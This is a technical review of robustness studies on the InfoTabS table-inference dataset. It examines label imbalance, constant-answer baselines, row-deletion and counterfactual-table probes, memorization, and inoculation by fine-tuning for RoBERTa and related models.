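With all rows, six of the eight PET models did worse than the classifier. Changing the format moved the classifier's score by almost 30 points here, but by less than 10 on each of the other thirteen sets. The classifier also scored 52% on a sample of 100 number + paraphrase items after the evaluator had corrected the labels.

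A mistake in running this one test or recording its result would explain the low score better than a bad training run or a typing error. A bad training run is unlikely because the classifier did about as well as expected on the other number sets. The score also appears in both versions of the paper, so it isn't a typing error from the final edit. Whatever the cause, the figures don't support the claim that PET doubles accuracy on these edits.

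### What the human check measured

The evaluator labelled 100 random items from each set and rated their grammar at 4.5 out of 5 on average. Agreement with the labels assigned by rule ranged from 99% for character edits to 77% for number + characters and number + paraphrase. The paper's summary says that half of the sets exceeded 95%, but by its own figures only four did (characters, name, negation + name and number + name). It also counts eleven sets above 80%, including number + negation, which was at exactly 80%.

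For the weakest sets, the paper suggests that paraphrasing after a number change turned some contradictions into neutral hypotheses. Most of the errors probably came from the number rule, since 19 of 100 labels were wrong with number edits alone. When paraphrasing was added, correct labels fell further, from 81% to 77%, but this drop is within the sampling error of such small samples, about four points each.

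The 99% for character edits is surprisingly high. These edits keep the original gold label, and misspelling a sentence can't make its label more accurate, but the readers recruited by Gupta, Mehta and colleagues agreed with the gold labels of the unedited hypotheses only 80% to 84% of the time. The evaluator probably knew the original labels, or judged only whether each edit had the intended effect. If so, the check can find errors that the rules introduced, but not disputed labels carried over from InfoTabS.

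Shankarampeta and colleagues also tested the models on the sampled items after correcting labels and grammar. These are the results for the classifier with four rows:

| Test set | Full set, rule labels | 100 items, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 66.3% | 66% |
| Location | 69.65% | 64% |
| Characters | 56.88% | 62% |
| Number | 54.9% | 62% |
| Negation | 46.46% | 43% |
| Name | 32.4% | 36% |
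| Number + paraphrase + name | 15.08% | 18% |

Some scores rose and others fell. Across thirteen sets, the average change was less than one point, and no set changed by more than about eight. These figures leave out the number + characters set, whose corrected score of 5% is probably a misprint, since the full set gave 53%. Some of each difference is due to chance, because the first column covers the full set and the second only a sample. But if wrong labels were the main reason for the low scores, correcting the labels should have raised the scores considerably, and it did not.

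### Why 33% is the wrong comparison

The paper lists random guessing, at 33.33%, in the middle of its results, and the workshop version notes that scores on some sets fall below it. Random guessing scores about a third on any test set, but the constant-answer baseline depends on how many items have each label, and several of the editing rules unbalance the labels in InfoTabS.

The following figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the hypotheses in each set were split equally among the labels before the edit and that the rules worked as described. The last column is for a hypothetical reader who judges every original hypothesis correctly but doesn't notice the edit.

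| Test sets | Correct labels after the edit | Best constant answer | Reader who misses the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, paraphrase | One third each | 33% | 100% |
| Negation, negation + characters | One third each | 33% | 33% |
| Location, number, number + characters, number + paraphrase | Two thirds contradiction, one third neutral | 67% ("contradiction") | 67% |
| Number + negation | Two thirds entailment, one third neutral | 67% ("entailment") | 67% |
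| The five sets with name edits | All neutral | 100% ("neutral") | 33% |

The rows for negation are based on the assumption that a negated contradiction becomes an entailment, as in the workshop version. The human check supports this assumption. If the researchers had kept such hypotheses and labelled them contradictions, about a third of the labels in the negation set would be wrong, but the evaluator rejected only 7 of 100 examples.

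A constant answer therefore scores 33% on only four of the fourteen sets. On the location set, the classifier's 67.6% is about what it would get by always answering "contradiction", even though it is twice the chance level. Its 56.1% on number edits is about 11 points below the always-"contradiction" baseline.

### What the name scores measure

Every item in the five sets with name edits has the label neutral, so a model's accuracy on them is the share of items it labels neutral. The classifier labeled 32.7% of the hypotheses with a new name neutral. About a third of the originals were presumably neutral, so one would expect this result if changing the name had no effect on the model.

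The model would get the same low score if it noticed every new name but followed the competing rule of Gupta, Bhat and colleagues. It would answer "contradiction" for the edited entailments and contradictions, and "neutral" only for the third of the examples that were neutral from the start. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model ignores the names or notices them and applies a different rule.

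PET's lower scores are ambiguous for the same reason. The basic PET model answered "neutral" to 24.7% of these hypotheses, and the version that hides whole words during training did so for 19.0%. Shankarampeta and colleagues' error analysis found that PET models often mislabel neutral hypotheses as entailments, and that adding a classifier reduces this problem. Adding one also raised the name scores of all four PET models, to between 28.9% and 33.4%. PET's weakness on names may therefore reflect a general tendency to answer "neutral" too rarely.

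The classifier's share of neutral answers fell to 19.1% with negation + name, although inserting "not" shouldn't change the label of a neutral hypothesis. "Not" is probably associated with contradiction in InfoTabS, as it is in other NLI datasets. Shankarampeta and colleagues sorted a small sample of the development set by type of reasoning, and all six negated hypotheses that people labelled correctly were contradictions. A model that had learned this pattern would change some of its neutral answers to "contradiction".

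### Fewer neutral hypotheses with numbers

The classifier did worst on number + name and on number + paraphrase + name, answering "neutral" for only 15.7% and 13.0% of the items. A reader who missed the edits would score much higher, at one third, if the originals had equal numbers of each label. InfoTabS is balanced as a whole, but its hypotheses that contain numbers may not be, because neutral sentences are often about something the table doesn't mention, such as an opinion, and are then less likely to need a number.

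The sample sorted by type of reasoning supports this explanation. Among the hypotheses that people labelled correctly, only 3 of the 21 that required numerical reasoning (14%) were neutral, as were 11 of the 55 that required reasoning about time (20%). If the share of neutral hypotheses among all those with numbers is in this range, a model that missed both the new name and the new number would score between 14% and 20% on number + name, and the classifier scored 15.7%. Absurd years could have a similar effect by leading a model to answer "contradiction" rather than "neutral".

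The same imbalance would raise the constant-answer baseline for the number set. If only 15% of its items are neutral, always answering "contradiction" would score 85%, far above the classifier's 56.1%.

The classifier may still have learned something. Suppose it ignores number edits, gets 76.56% of the originals right for each label, and divides its errors equally between the two wrong answers. It would score 55% if the originals were balanced across labels and 49% if 15% were neutral. The measured 56.1% is only slightly higher, so most of the number edits may have left the model's answer unchanged. This estimate is rough because nobody reported the classifier's accuracy on the unedited versions of these 837 hypotheses, and sentences with numbers may be harder than average. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues later compared results on the unedited and edited versions when they used the edits to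 test large language models.

### What a confusion table would settle

The paper gives the size of each edited set but not the number of items with each label. Shankarampeta and colleagues released the sets, so anyone can count the labels and replace the calculated baselines with exact ones. To decide between the explanations, we also need a confusion table, which shows how often a model gave each answer to items with each correct label. Ideally, the table for these sets would also separate items by the label they had before the edit.

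The most informative hypotheses are those that were originally entailments. After a name edit, a model that ignores the new name still predicts "entailment", one that follows the paper's rule predicts "neutral", and one that follows the competing rule predicts "contradiction". After a number or location edit, a model that ignores the change still predicts "entailment". A model that compares the new value with the table predicts "contradiction", but so does a model that always predicts "contradiction". The neutral items distinguish these two models, because the second gets all of them wrong.

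For negation, the most useful items are those that were contradictions before the edit. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction gets these wrong, but gets the negated entailments right. The classifier's overall score of 53.7% is well above the 33% for a reader who misses the edit, so it did respond to negation. But that score averages the two groups, so it is unclear whether the classifier handled both or only the negated entailments.

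Misspellings lowered the classifier's score by 14 points when combined with negation, about as much as they did on their own, but by less than 2 points when combined with a number edit. One possible reason is that the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often when it can't interpret a sentence, which would raise its score on a set where most labels are contradictions. A confusion table for the character set would show whether this happens.

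The imbalance also affects models trained on such edits. When Gupta, Pandya and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on 500 number edits, its accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.4% on number edits but fell from 72.72% to 62.06% on alpha-1. A model could produce this pattern just by answering "entailment" less often, since none of the number edits are entailments.

Balanced test sets such as alpha-2 avoid the problem. *TabPert* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presented software for editing the table instead, with a person choosing the new label. Always giving the most frequent label scores 33.33% on both the original and the edited data. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 78.91% on the originals to 61.26% on the edited versions, while people scored 84.8% and 85.8%. Neither a change in the mix of labels nor harder questions can explain the drop in RoBERTa's accuracy.

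## Controlled probes of what the model relies on

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by almost 18 points on the tables that Jain and colleagues altered with TabPert, but accuracy alone doesn't show why. The model may have judged each hypothesis by its wording, recalled real facts that the altered table no longer contained, used the wrong rows, or handled odd combinations of facts badly.

Researchers can narrow down the cause of a model's errors with a control, a second edit that resembles the first in everything except the feature being tested. If new names lower a model's accuracy only when they change the correct label, the problem isn't that the names are unfamiliar. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues applied this idea to InfoTabS by editing hypotheses, deleting rows and altering the facts in tables. They tested a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on the ordinary training set, along with a hypothesis-only version.

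### Edits to the hypothesis

The researchers made 2,891 edited hypotheses from entailments and contradictions in alpha-1 by changing names, numbers, dates and quantifiers or adding negations and descriptive clauses. The label stayed the same in 1,203 cases and flipped in 1,688. Some hypotheses had several edited versions and others had none, so they sampled one version per original. They did the same with hypotheses from the training set.

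| Model and data | Originals | Edited, same label | Edited, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, alpha-1 | 68.94% | 69.56% | 51.48% |
| Hypothesis only, alpha-1 | 63.52% | 60.27% | 31.02% |
| Full model, training set | 99.44% | 92.98% | 53.92% |
| Hypothesis only, training set | 96.39% | 70.23% | 19.23% |

On alpha-1, edits that kept the label did not lower the full model's score, while edits that flipped it lowered the score by 17 points. The drop therefore can't be explained by the model being confused by any change of wording. The control is imperfect, though, because the two groups contain different kinds of edits. Adding "not" normally flips the label, so a weakness with negation would lower only the score on label-flipping edits, in the last column.

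Gupta, Bhat and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the information in the hypothesis and relies on patterns in its structure. Their figures suggest a weaker conclusion. A model that always repeated its answer to the original would be right about a flipped example only if it had been wrong about the original. If the originals of the flipped examples were about as easy as the rest, its accuracy on the flipped examples would be at most 31% on alpha-1 and 0.6% on the training set. The full model scored 51.48% and 53.92%, so on that assumption it switched to the correct label in at least a fifth of the alpha-1 cases and more than half of the training cases.

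The hypothesis-only model scored 31.02% on alpha-1. This is below the corresponding limit of 36%, so a model that never responds to the edits could have scored the same. Access to the table raised accuracy by 5 points on the originals and by 20 on the flipped examples. The full model therefore used the table, but not reliably enough to overcome the influence of the hypothesis's wording.

### Deleting rows

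The table about *Breakfast in America* entails that the record is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes. Deleting the Length row changes the correct label to neutral, while deleting the Producer row leaves the label unchanged. A model that relies on the table should therefore change its prediction only after the first deletion.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues had crowd workers mark the relevant rows for all 7,200 pairs in the development and test sets. Most hypotheses needed only one or two rows. In 82.4% of cases, at least three of the five workers marked the same rows.

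The table below shows how often the model's answer was wrong after each change, averaged over the three test sets. When relevant rows are deleted, an entailment or contradiction answer should become neutral. In every other case, any change in the answer counts as an error.

| Answer before the change | Relevant rows deleted | Irrelevant rows deleted | Rows shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 75.80% | 6.07% | 12.02% |
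| Neutral | 7.66% | 4.15% | 8.79% |
| Contradiction | 78.64% | 5.98% | 11.36% |

Deleting the relevant rows turned only about 24% of entailment answers and 21% of contradiction answers neutral, and most of the others stayed the same. The relevant rows did have some influence, since deleting irrelevant rows changed only 6% of entailment answers.

Shuffling the rows removes no information, yet it changed more of the model's answers than deleting an irrelevant row did. Some of the changes in its answers after a deletion may therefore come from general instability rather than from what the deleted row contained.

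Another test replaced one of several values in a row, for example one genre with another. The answer changed in a forbidden way less than 0.5% of the time, which Gupta, Bhat and colleagues count in the model's favour. But a model that overlooked the new value would also have kept its answer, even though some of these replacements should have changed the label.

### Right answers without the right rows

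The researchers then deleted rows one at a time and counted a row as used if deleting it changed the model's answer. For 4,600 pairs labelled entailment or contradiction, they compared these rows with the ones people had marked. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Rows the model used | Share of all pairs | Used these rows and was right | Accuracy within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
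| All relevant rows | 27% | 21% | 78% |
| Some relevant rows | 21% | 12% | 57% |
| Only irrelevant rows, or none | 52% | 37% | 71% |

The model was right on 70% of the pairs, but it was both right and using all the relevant rows on only 21%. For 46% of the pairs, no single row deletion changed its answer, and Gupta, Bhat and colleagues say the model ignored the premise completely in these cases. According to the human annotations, fewer than 2% of the pairs can be judged without any row.

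The model was nearly as accurate when it used no relevant row as when it used all of them. Artifacts could explain much of this, since a hypothesis-only model gets about 60% of alpha-1 right. But the deletion test may also have missed rows the model used.

### Does an unchanged answer mean an unused row?

Two rows can support the same answer. The table entails that *Breakfast in America* was recorded before 1980, and either of two rows is enough to show it. The Recorded row gives 1978, and another row gives a release date of March 1979, by which time the album must already have been recorded. Someone who reads both rows can still correctly answer entailment after losing either one, so deleting one row at a time would suggest that neither was used.

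In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model is right to keep its answer after some of the evidence is removed. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a related model, to check claims against Wikipedia text. They then removed sentences or phrases from the evidence and asked people whether the rest was still enough to judge the claim.

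| Models' view of the shortened evidence | People found it insufficient | People found it sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: still sufficient | 430 | 570 |
| The models disagreed | 823 | 177 |
| All three: no longer sufficient | 972 | 28 |

People almost always agreed when all three models found the evidence insufficient. When none of the models did, people also agreed with them more often than not, so keeping the answer was usually correct. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues avoided most harmless deletions by choosing rows that people had marked as relevant. But they don't report asking anyone whether the remaining rows still settled the hypothesis, so their failure rates of 76% and 79% may be somewhat too high.

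A deleted row may also have changed the model's scores for the three labels without changing which was highest. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) studied this effect in question answering by deleting either a sentence that supported the answer or another of exactly the same length, so the amount of missing text couldn't explain a difference. In their development data, the model gave the same answer after both deletions in 63% to 78% of cases.

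Lei and Liu then compared the scores that the model gave to every possible first word of its answer. In 82.7% of the cases with unchanged answers, the scores shifted more when the supporting sentence was deleted than after the control deletion, compared with 50% expected by chance. The supporting sentence had therefore influenced the model's output even though deleting it didn't change the answer. RoBERTa's label scores on InfoTabS might show similar shifts, so an unchanged label is not enough to conclude that RoBERTa ignored the table completely.

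A model's reaction to incomplete inputs also depends on whether it saw such inputs in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that when these inputs are unfamiliar, the reaction partly reflects accidents such as the random numbers from which training started. The paper proposes adding shortened inputs to the training data, which lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

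A table with one row removed still looks ordinary, so the problem is milder here than for sentences with missing words. But most neutral hypotheses in InfoTabS involve information that such tables don't usually contain. The model has probably seen few examples in which a plain statement about a release date is neutral because the date is missing. It may have learned to use the Released row without learning what to answer when that row is missing.

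### Tables that contradict the real world

RoBERTa's pre-training text included Wikipedia, the source of the InfoTabS tables, so the model may remember some of the facts it is supposed to read. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues tested this with counterfactual tables, which they made in three ways:

- **Swapping rows.** The album *Breakfast in America* gets the 125-minute length of the film *Bridesmaids*, and the film gets the album's length. The hypotheses move with the values. "Bridesmaids has a running time of over 3 hrs" becomes a statement about the album and is still a contradiction.
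- **Swapping titles.** The album's table gets the title *Bridesmaids*, and it now entails "Bridesmaids is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes".
- **Flipping labels by hand.** Three annotators changed tables so that an unchanged hypothesis received the opposite label. They produced 885 examples from the training set and 942 from alpha-1.

The two kinds of swap keep the label, so they serve as the control for the manual flips.

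| Model and data | Originals | Altered table, same label | Altered table, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, alpha-1 | 71.99% | 69.65% | 44.01% |
| Hypothesis only, alpha-1 | 60.89% | 58.19% | 27.68% |
| Full model, training set | 94.38% | 78.53% | 48.70% |
| Hypothesis only, training set | 99.94% | 82.23% | 0.06% |

On alpha-1, false facts alone lowered the full model's score by 2.3 points, while the flips lowered it by 28. Part of the larger drop is due to wrong labels, since only about 87% of the flipped labels are correct and even a perfect reader could score only about 87%. The full model again did better than a model that never changes its answer, which could score at most 28%.

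The small loss on the control is evidence against a strong reliance on memory. After a swap, an entailed hypothesis is usually false in the real world, like the one about *Bridesmaids*. A model that relied on its memory more than on the table would have rejected many such hypotheses. On the training set, the model lost 16 points after the swaps, but the hypothesis-only model lost even more, so much of the loss probably comes from changes to sentences that the models had memorized.

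### Artifacts or remembered facts?

To separate the two explanations, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues looked at flipped examples where the full model was right about only one of the two versions. They divided these by whether the hypothesis-only model was right about the original. The figures are shares of all flipped examples from alpha-1:

| Hypothesis-only model on the original | Full model right only on the original | Full model right only on the altered table |
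|---|---|---|
| Right | 33.12% | 6.48% |
| Wrong | 11.79% | 11.43% |

They reason that artifacts can't explain the full model's success on an original example that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so they attribute the errors in the 11.79% cell to remembered facts. In the 33.12% cell, the hypothesis alone was enough to get the original answer right, but they suggest that memory contributed to those errors too.

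The cell next to the 11.79% weakens this argument. Memory should help with true facts and hurt with false ones, so the full model should be right on only the original table much more often than on only the altered one. When the hypothesis-only model was wrong, these two outcomes were almost equally common, occurring in about 111 and 108 of the 942 examples.

This near tie doesn't prove that memory had no effect, because artifacts may have offset any such effect. If the wording of a hypothesis suggests entailment but the original label is contradiction, the wording is misleading for the original and helpful for the flipped version. The fairest comparison would use the examples where the hypothesis-only model answered neutral, since that answer is wrong for both versions. Its two scores imply that this happened in about 11% of the examples, but the paper doesn't report the full model's results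 for them separately.

The hypothesis-only model also doesn't reliably separate artifacts from memory, because it starts from the same pre-trained RoBERTa. It may label "Breakfast in America was released in 1979" as true from memory, without seeing the table.

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a hypothesis-only model fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained a hypothesis-only BERT model that scored 70.10% on SNLI. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples it had failed without the noun. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". The model correctly answered contradiction, probably because people in the training captions tend to smile at cameras. A similar pattern in InfoTabS could connect the wording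 of a hypothesis with the table's title or with a row that the annotators didn't change.

Wrong labels also add to the 11.79%. If an alteration failed to flip the label, a model that rightly kept its answer is scored as right on the original and wrong on the altered version. With about 13% of the labels wrong and 72% of the original answers right, this could affect nearly 10% of all examples, spread over the two cells in that column. The 11.79% therefore doesn't reliably estimate how often remembered facts caused an error. The evidence for artifacts is stronger, because the full model did better on the originals mainly where the hypothesis-only model was also right.

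### A more direct test of memory

Questions with open answers make it easier to detect when a model relies on remembered facts. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer wherever it occurred in a passage. One edited passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. If the model still answers "Germany", it can't have taken the name from the passage.

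They considered only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers after the change and *p*ₛ the share of new ones, the memorization ratio is

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

The ratio excludes answers that match neither name. For example, a model that gives the original answer 20% of the time and the new one 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.29.

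A T5 model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time, and one trained on Google search questions up to 20%. This rate was highest for questions from the training data and much lower for unfamiliar ones, so the models memorized some of these answers during fine-tuning. An NLI label can't reveal this kind of memorization, because a model can answer "entailment" after remembering a fact, following an artifact or misreading a row.

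One could still test whether memory causes the errors in NLI by first asking the model about the facts without the table. If it does, the errors should be concentrated on facts the model knows. *The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026), a recent study of counterfactual tables, also lacks this check. Wang and Liu altered facts in a football database and asked 214 questions about each version. GPT-5.4-Mini made no errors when it only had to look up a value in one table. With the altered facts, its accuracy fell from 94.94% to 84.81% on questions that required connecting several tables, and from 77.03% to 58.11% on those that also required steps such as comparing dates or counting.

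These losses are 8 of 79 questions and 14 of 74. Wang and Liu attribute them to memory, partly because many of the models' explanations for changed answers cited real-world facts. They plan to add a test without tables and check whether the wrong answers match the original database.

### Artifacts do not always win

A model trained on data with strong artifacts can still learn to use the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple model based on short word sequences labelled correctly. They left each hypothesis unchanged and rewrote the premise to change the correct label. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the premise's scene from a green field to the Sahara.

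They made 50 such edits for each change of label. An ordinary RoBERTa model was right on 76% of the changes from entailment to contradiction and 90% of those from contradiction to entailment. It did worst on changes from neutral to entailment, with 42%. The word-sequence model scored only 16% across all 300 edited SNLI examples.

Both studies used RoBERTa, but for changes between entailment and contradiction, the average of 83% is almost twice the 44.01% on altered tables. SNLI has more than thirty times as many examples as the InfoTabS training set, and its premises are single sentences. Either difference could make it easier to learn how a premise affects the label. Artifacts in the training data therefore do not make the failure on InfoTabS unavoidable.

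### Changing the table or the hypothesis

TabPert lets researchers compare label changes made by editing the table with those made by editing the hypothesis. Jain and colleagues took 47 tables and their 423 hypotheses from alpha-1 and planned three altered versions of each table. For version A, annotators kept the hypotheses and changed the table to swap entailments and contradictions. For version B, they swapped the labels by editing the hypotheses, and for version C they wrote new, related hypotheses. They could also change the table in versions B and C. The finished set has 982 pairs on only 109 tables because the annotators completed few C versions.

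A program filled the tables with values from other rows and tables, and people then corrected inconsistencies, such as an album released before it was recorded. This took about seven minutes for a table with nine hypotheses, compared with more than thirty in a spreadsheet.

One original table gives the film *Flatliners* a budget of $26 million and box-office earnings of $61.3 million, which entails the hypothesis that the film made over double what it cost. An annotator changed the figures to $85 million and $140.7 million, making the hypothesis false, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment.

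| How the annotator changed the example | Altered examples | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped the label through the table | 230 | 79.13% | 46.09% |
| Flipped the label through the hypothesis | 235 | 75.74% | 58.30% |
| Flipped the label through both | 73 | 72.60% | 54.79% |
| Added true information to the hypothesis | 163 | 87.73% | 73.62% |
| Wrote a completely new hypothesis | 74 | 70.27% | 75.68% |

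Editing the table to flip the label lowered accuracy by 33 points, and editing the hypothesis to flip it lowered accuracy by 17. The final scores differ by 12 points, more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Jain and colleagues found no significant difference between versions A, B and C as a whole, but those averages include neutral hypotheses, which dilute the effect of the flips.

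Artifacts can explain why table edits are harder. When only the table changes, every misleading pattern in the hypothesis remains, whereas editing the hypothesis may remove some. Memorized facts are a less likely explanation, because the tables used for hypothesis edits usually contained false facts too.

The rows that a hypothesis doesn't need also affected the results. When the model received only the relevant rows, accuracy fell by 4.8 points on the original examples but rose by 4.6 points on the altered ones. The other rows apparently helped the model with real tables and misled it on altered ones, and this may be because they contain artifacts or help the model recall facts about the subject.

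### One model and two labels

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues ran their probes only on RoBERTa-large, because repeating them on other models would have taken too much computing time. They expected similar results for BERT and ALBERT. But when Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are closely related, on the same deletions, ALBERT detected missing evidence most often and BERT least often.

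The scores for edited hypotheses and flipped tables cover only entailments and contradictions, although the model could also answer neutral. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues describe the model's 44.01% on flipped tables as close to random. That is above the 33% expected from random guessing but below the constant-answer baseline, which is about 50% if both labels are equally common. The score also doesn't distinguish errors where the model repeated its old answer from errors where it switched to neutral.

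## Fine-tuning on edited examples

A model that fails on edited hypotheses may lack the ability the edits require, or its training data may have contained no similar examples. It is hard to tell which by testing the finished model. Shankarampeta and colleagues wrote that they did not know which explanation applied to their fourteen test sets, and suggested training the models further on some edited examples to find out. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced this method, named after the use of a small amount of a pathogen to vaccinate a patient.

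### How inoculation works

Inoculation takes three steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary data and measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the edited one. The difference is the performance gap.
2. Continue training on a small number of edited examples that don't occur in the edited test set. Liu and colleagues used up to 1,000, and stopped when accuracy on the ordinary development set had not improved for five passes through the examples.
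3. Measure accuracy on both test sets again.

They interpret the result as follows:

| Ordinary test set | Edited test set | Likely reason for the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same | The gap closes | The training data lacked variety |
| Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy stays the same | The model is too weak to learn what the edits require |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may or may not rise | Unclear: the edited examples conflict with the ordinary ones, for instance in their mix of labels or their artifacts |

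Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two of the systems that did badly on edited sentences in 2018, on examples from five of the six stress tests by Naik and colleagues. For the tests that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training data, were enough to close more than 90% of ESIM's accuracy gap between edited and ordinary pairs. ESIM also stayed accurate on ordinary pairs. Fine-tuning barely helped with misspellings or lengthened premises, and a version of ESIM that also processes individual characters did no better on misspellings.

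Later results support this diagnosis. Aspillaga and colleagues found that, on the same tests and without any inoculation, RoBERTa lost less than 5 points to misspellings and lengthened premises but more than 25 to each of the phrases added to the hypothesis. Using a stronger model therefore largely fixed the failures that Liu and colleagues had attributed to weak models, but not those they had attributed to the training data.

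On the numerical test, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and Decomposable Attention with 750, but both became much less accurate on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn arithmetic from so few examples. They found that three rules that check only whether "more than" or "less than" occurs, and in which sentence, label 82% of the 7,596 pairs correctly. The rules work because the neutral pairs are entailment pairs with the two sentences swapped, so most of the labels can be predicted from the position of the phrase.

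The same thing can happen in question answering. Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage, so a model can learn to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) uses edited sets to improve models rather than diagnose them, and discusses the risk of overfitting to the sets' artifacts.

Liu and colleagues left out the antonym test because all its pairs are contradictions. A model inoculated with it would learn to answer "contradiction" every time, scoring high on the edited set and low on ordinary pairs. Their method assumes that the labels of the edited examples are reasonably balanced, which is not true in either study of inoculation on tables.

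### Inoculation with edited hypotheses and altered tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues ran two inoculation experiments, training their RoBERTa-large model further on edited hypotheses with unchanged tables in one and on counterfactual tables in the other. Each experiment used 100, 200 or 300 examples.

| Inoculated with | Tested on | Before | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited hypotheses | All of alpha-1 | 74.88% | 67.44% | 67.24% |
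| | Alpha-1 originals, no neutrals | 68.94% | 68.05% | 68.36% |
| | Alpha-1, edited, same label | 69.56% | 65.67% | 66.29% |
| | Alpha-1, edited, flipped label | 51.48% | 57.91% | 57.49% |
| | Training tables, edited, flipped label | 53.92% | 79.25% | 78.74% |
| Counterfactual tables | All of alpha-1 | 74.88% | 69.72% | 67.34% |
| | Alpha-1 originals, no neutrals | 71.99% | 66.05% | 65.59% |
| | Alpha-1, altered, same label | 69.65% | 75.03% | 74.23% |
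| | Alpha-1, altered, flipped label | 44.01% | 50.40% | 52.09% |
| | Training tables, altered, flipped label | 48.70% | 57.62% | 63.58% |

With edited hypotheses, the score on flipped labels rose by 25 points for training tables but by only 6 for alpha-1. Part of the difference is that the training tables left more room to improve. The gap between originals and flipped examples was 46 points on the training tables and 17 on alpha-1, so inoculation closed 56% of the first gap and 37% of the second. On the training tables, the model already labelled 99.44% of the original hypotheses correctly, so it mainly had to learn that an edit can change the label. The alpha-1 hypotheses are unfamiliar, and the model often mislabels them even without an edit.

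The alpha-1 gain came with a drop of nearly 4 points in accuracy on edits that keep the label, apparently because the model became more oversensitive as it became less undersensitive. The average of the two edited scores therefore rose only from 60.5% to 61.8%.

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the edited examples conflict with the ordinary data. They suspect that the model exploits artifacts in each dataset that don't help on the other. They argue that a model that really reasoned about the table should handle both sets after such training.

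### Which answers got worse?

The edits covered only entailments and contradictions, so the model may have learned that neutral is rarely the right answer. The published scores allow a rough check. Accuracy on alpha-1 fell from 74.88% to 67.44%, or about 134 more errors among its 1,800 pairs. The 967 entailments and contradictions in the comparison with edited hypotheses account for only about 9 of these errors. The other 125 must be among the 600 neutral pairs and the 233 remaining entailments and contradictions. If accuracy on those 233 changed as it did on the 967, accuracy on neutral pairs fell from roughly 87% to 66%.

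Most of the loss therefore probably comes from the lack of neutral examples in the edited set. Liu and colleagues warned about this kind of result, which is weak evidence about whether RoBERTa can learn to handle both ordinary and edited hypotheses. A simple test would be to add neutral examples to the inoculation set.

Missing neutrals explain much less of the loss with counterfactual tables. The same calculation for 100 examples gives a fall of about 4 points on neutral pairs and 6 on the others. Artifacts in the hypothesis don't explain the loss well either. Swapping rows or titles keeps the label and nearly all of the hypothesis's wording, yet accuracy rose by 5 points on the swapped tables and fell by 6 on the originals. The model may have learned to rely less on remembered facts, which help with real tables and hurt with altered ones, but this should only have brought the two scores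 closer together, and the score on altered tables ended up 9 points higher. If the original and altered tables have different shares of entailments and contradictions, the model could have shifted towards one of those answers, which would account for the rest.

### Training on one kind of edit

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues inoculated RoBERTa-large with five kinds of edit: misspellings, negations, numbers, locations and paraphrases. They took many of the edited hypotheses from Shankarampeta and colleagues and chose a varied set of up to 1,500 for each kind. According to the paper's main text, 500 of these were for training and 1,000 for testing, but the appendix gives the opposite split. Each row below is for a model trained further on one kind of edit.

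| Further training on | Alpha-1 | Misspellings | Negation | Numbers | Locations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.72% | 57.30% | 46.90% | 67.20% | 70.20% | 67.10% |
| Misspellings | 75.28% | 59.20% | 43.70% | 64.30% | 66.00% | 68.30% |
| Negation | 66.94% | 52.80% | 71.90% | 69.60% | 69.70% | 62.40% |
| Numbers | 62.06% | 47.30% | 49.60% | 85.40% | 83.00% | 57.60% |
| Locations | 55.78% | 47.40% | 53.90% | 84.60% | 86.10% | 53.50% |
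| Paraphrases | 73.56% | 58.30% | 40.80% | 70.30% | 67.80% | 66.80% |

Training on negation raised the negation score by 25 points, almost to the level of alpha-1 before inoculation. Training on misspellings raised the misspelling score by only 2 points, and training on paraphrases didn't improve the paraphrase score. Training on numbers helped with locations nearly as much as training on locations did, and vice versa. Training on either lowered accuracy on alpha-1, misspellings and paraphrases by 10 points or more in nearly every case.

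The project page of Gupta, Pandya and colleagues gives 69.60% instead of 49.60% for the number-trained model on negation. This looks like a copying error, since 69.60% is the score of the negation-trained model on numbers.

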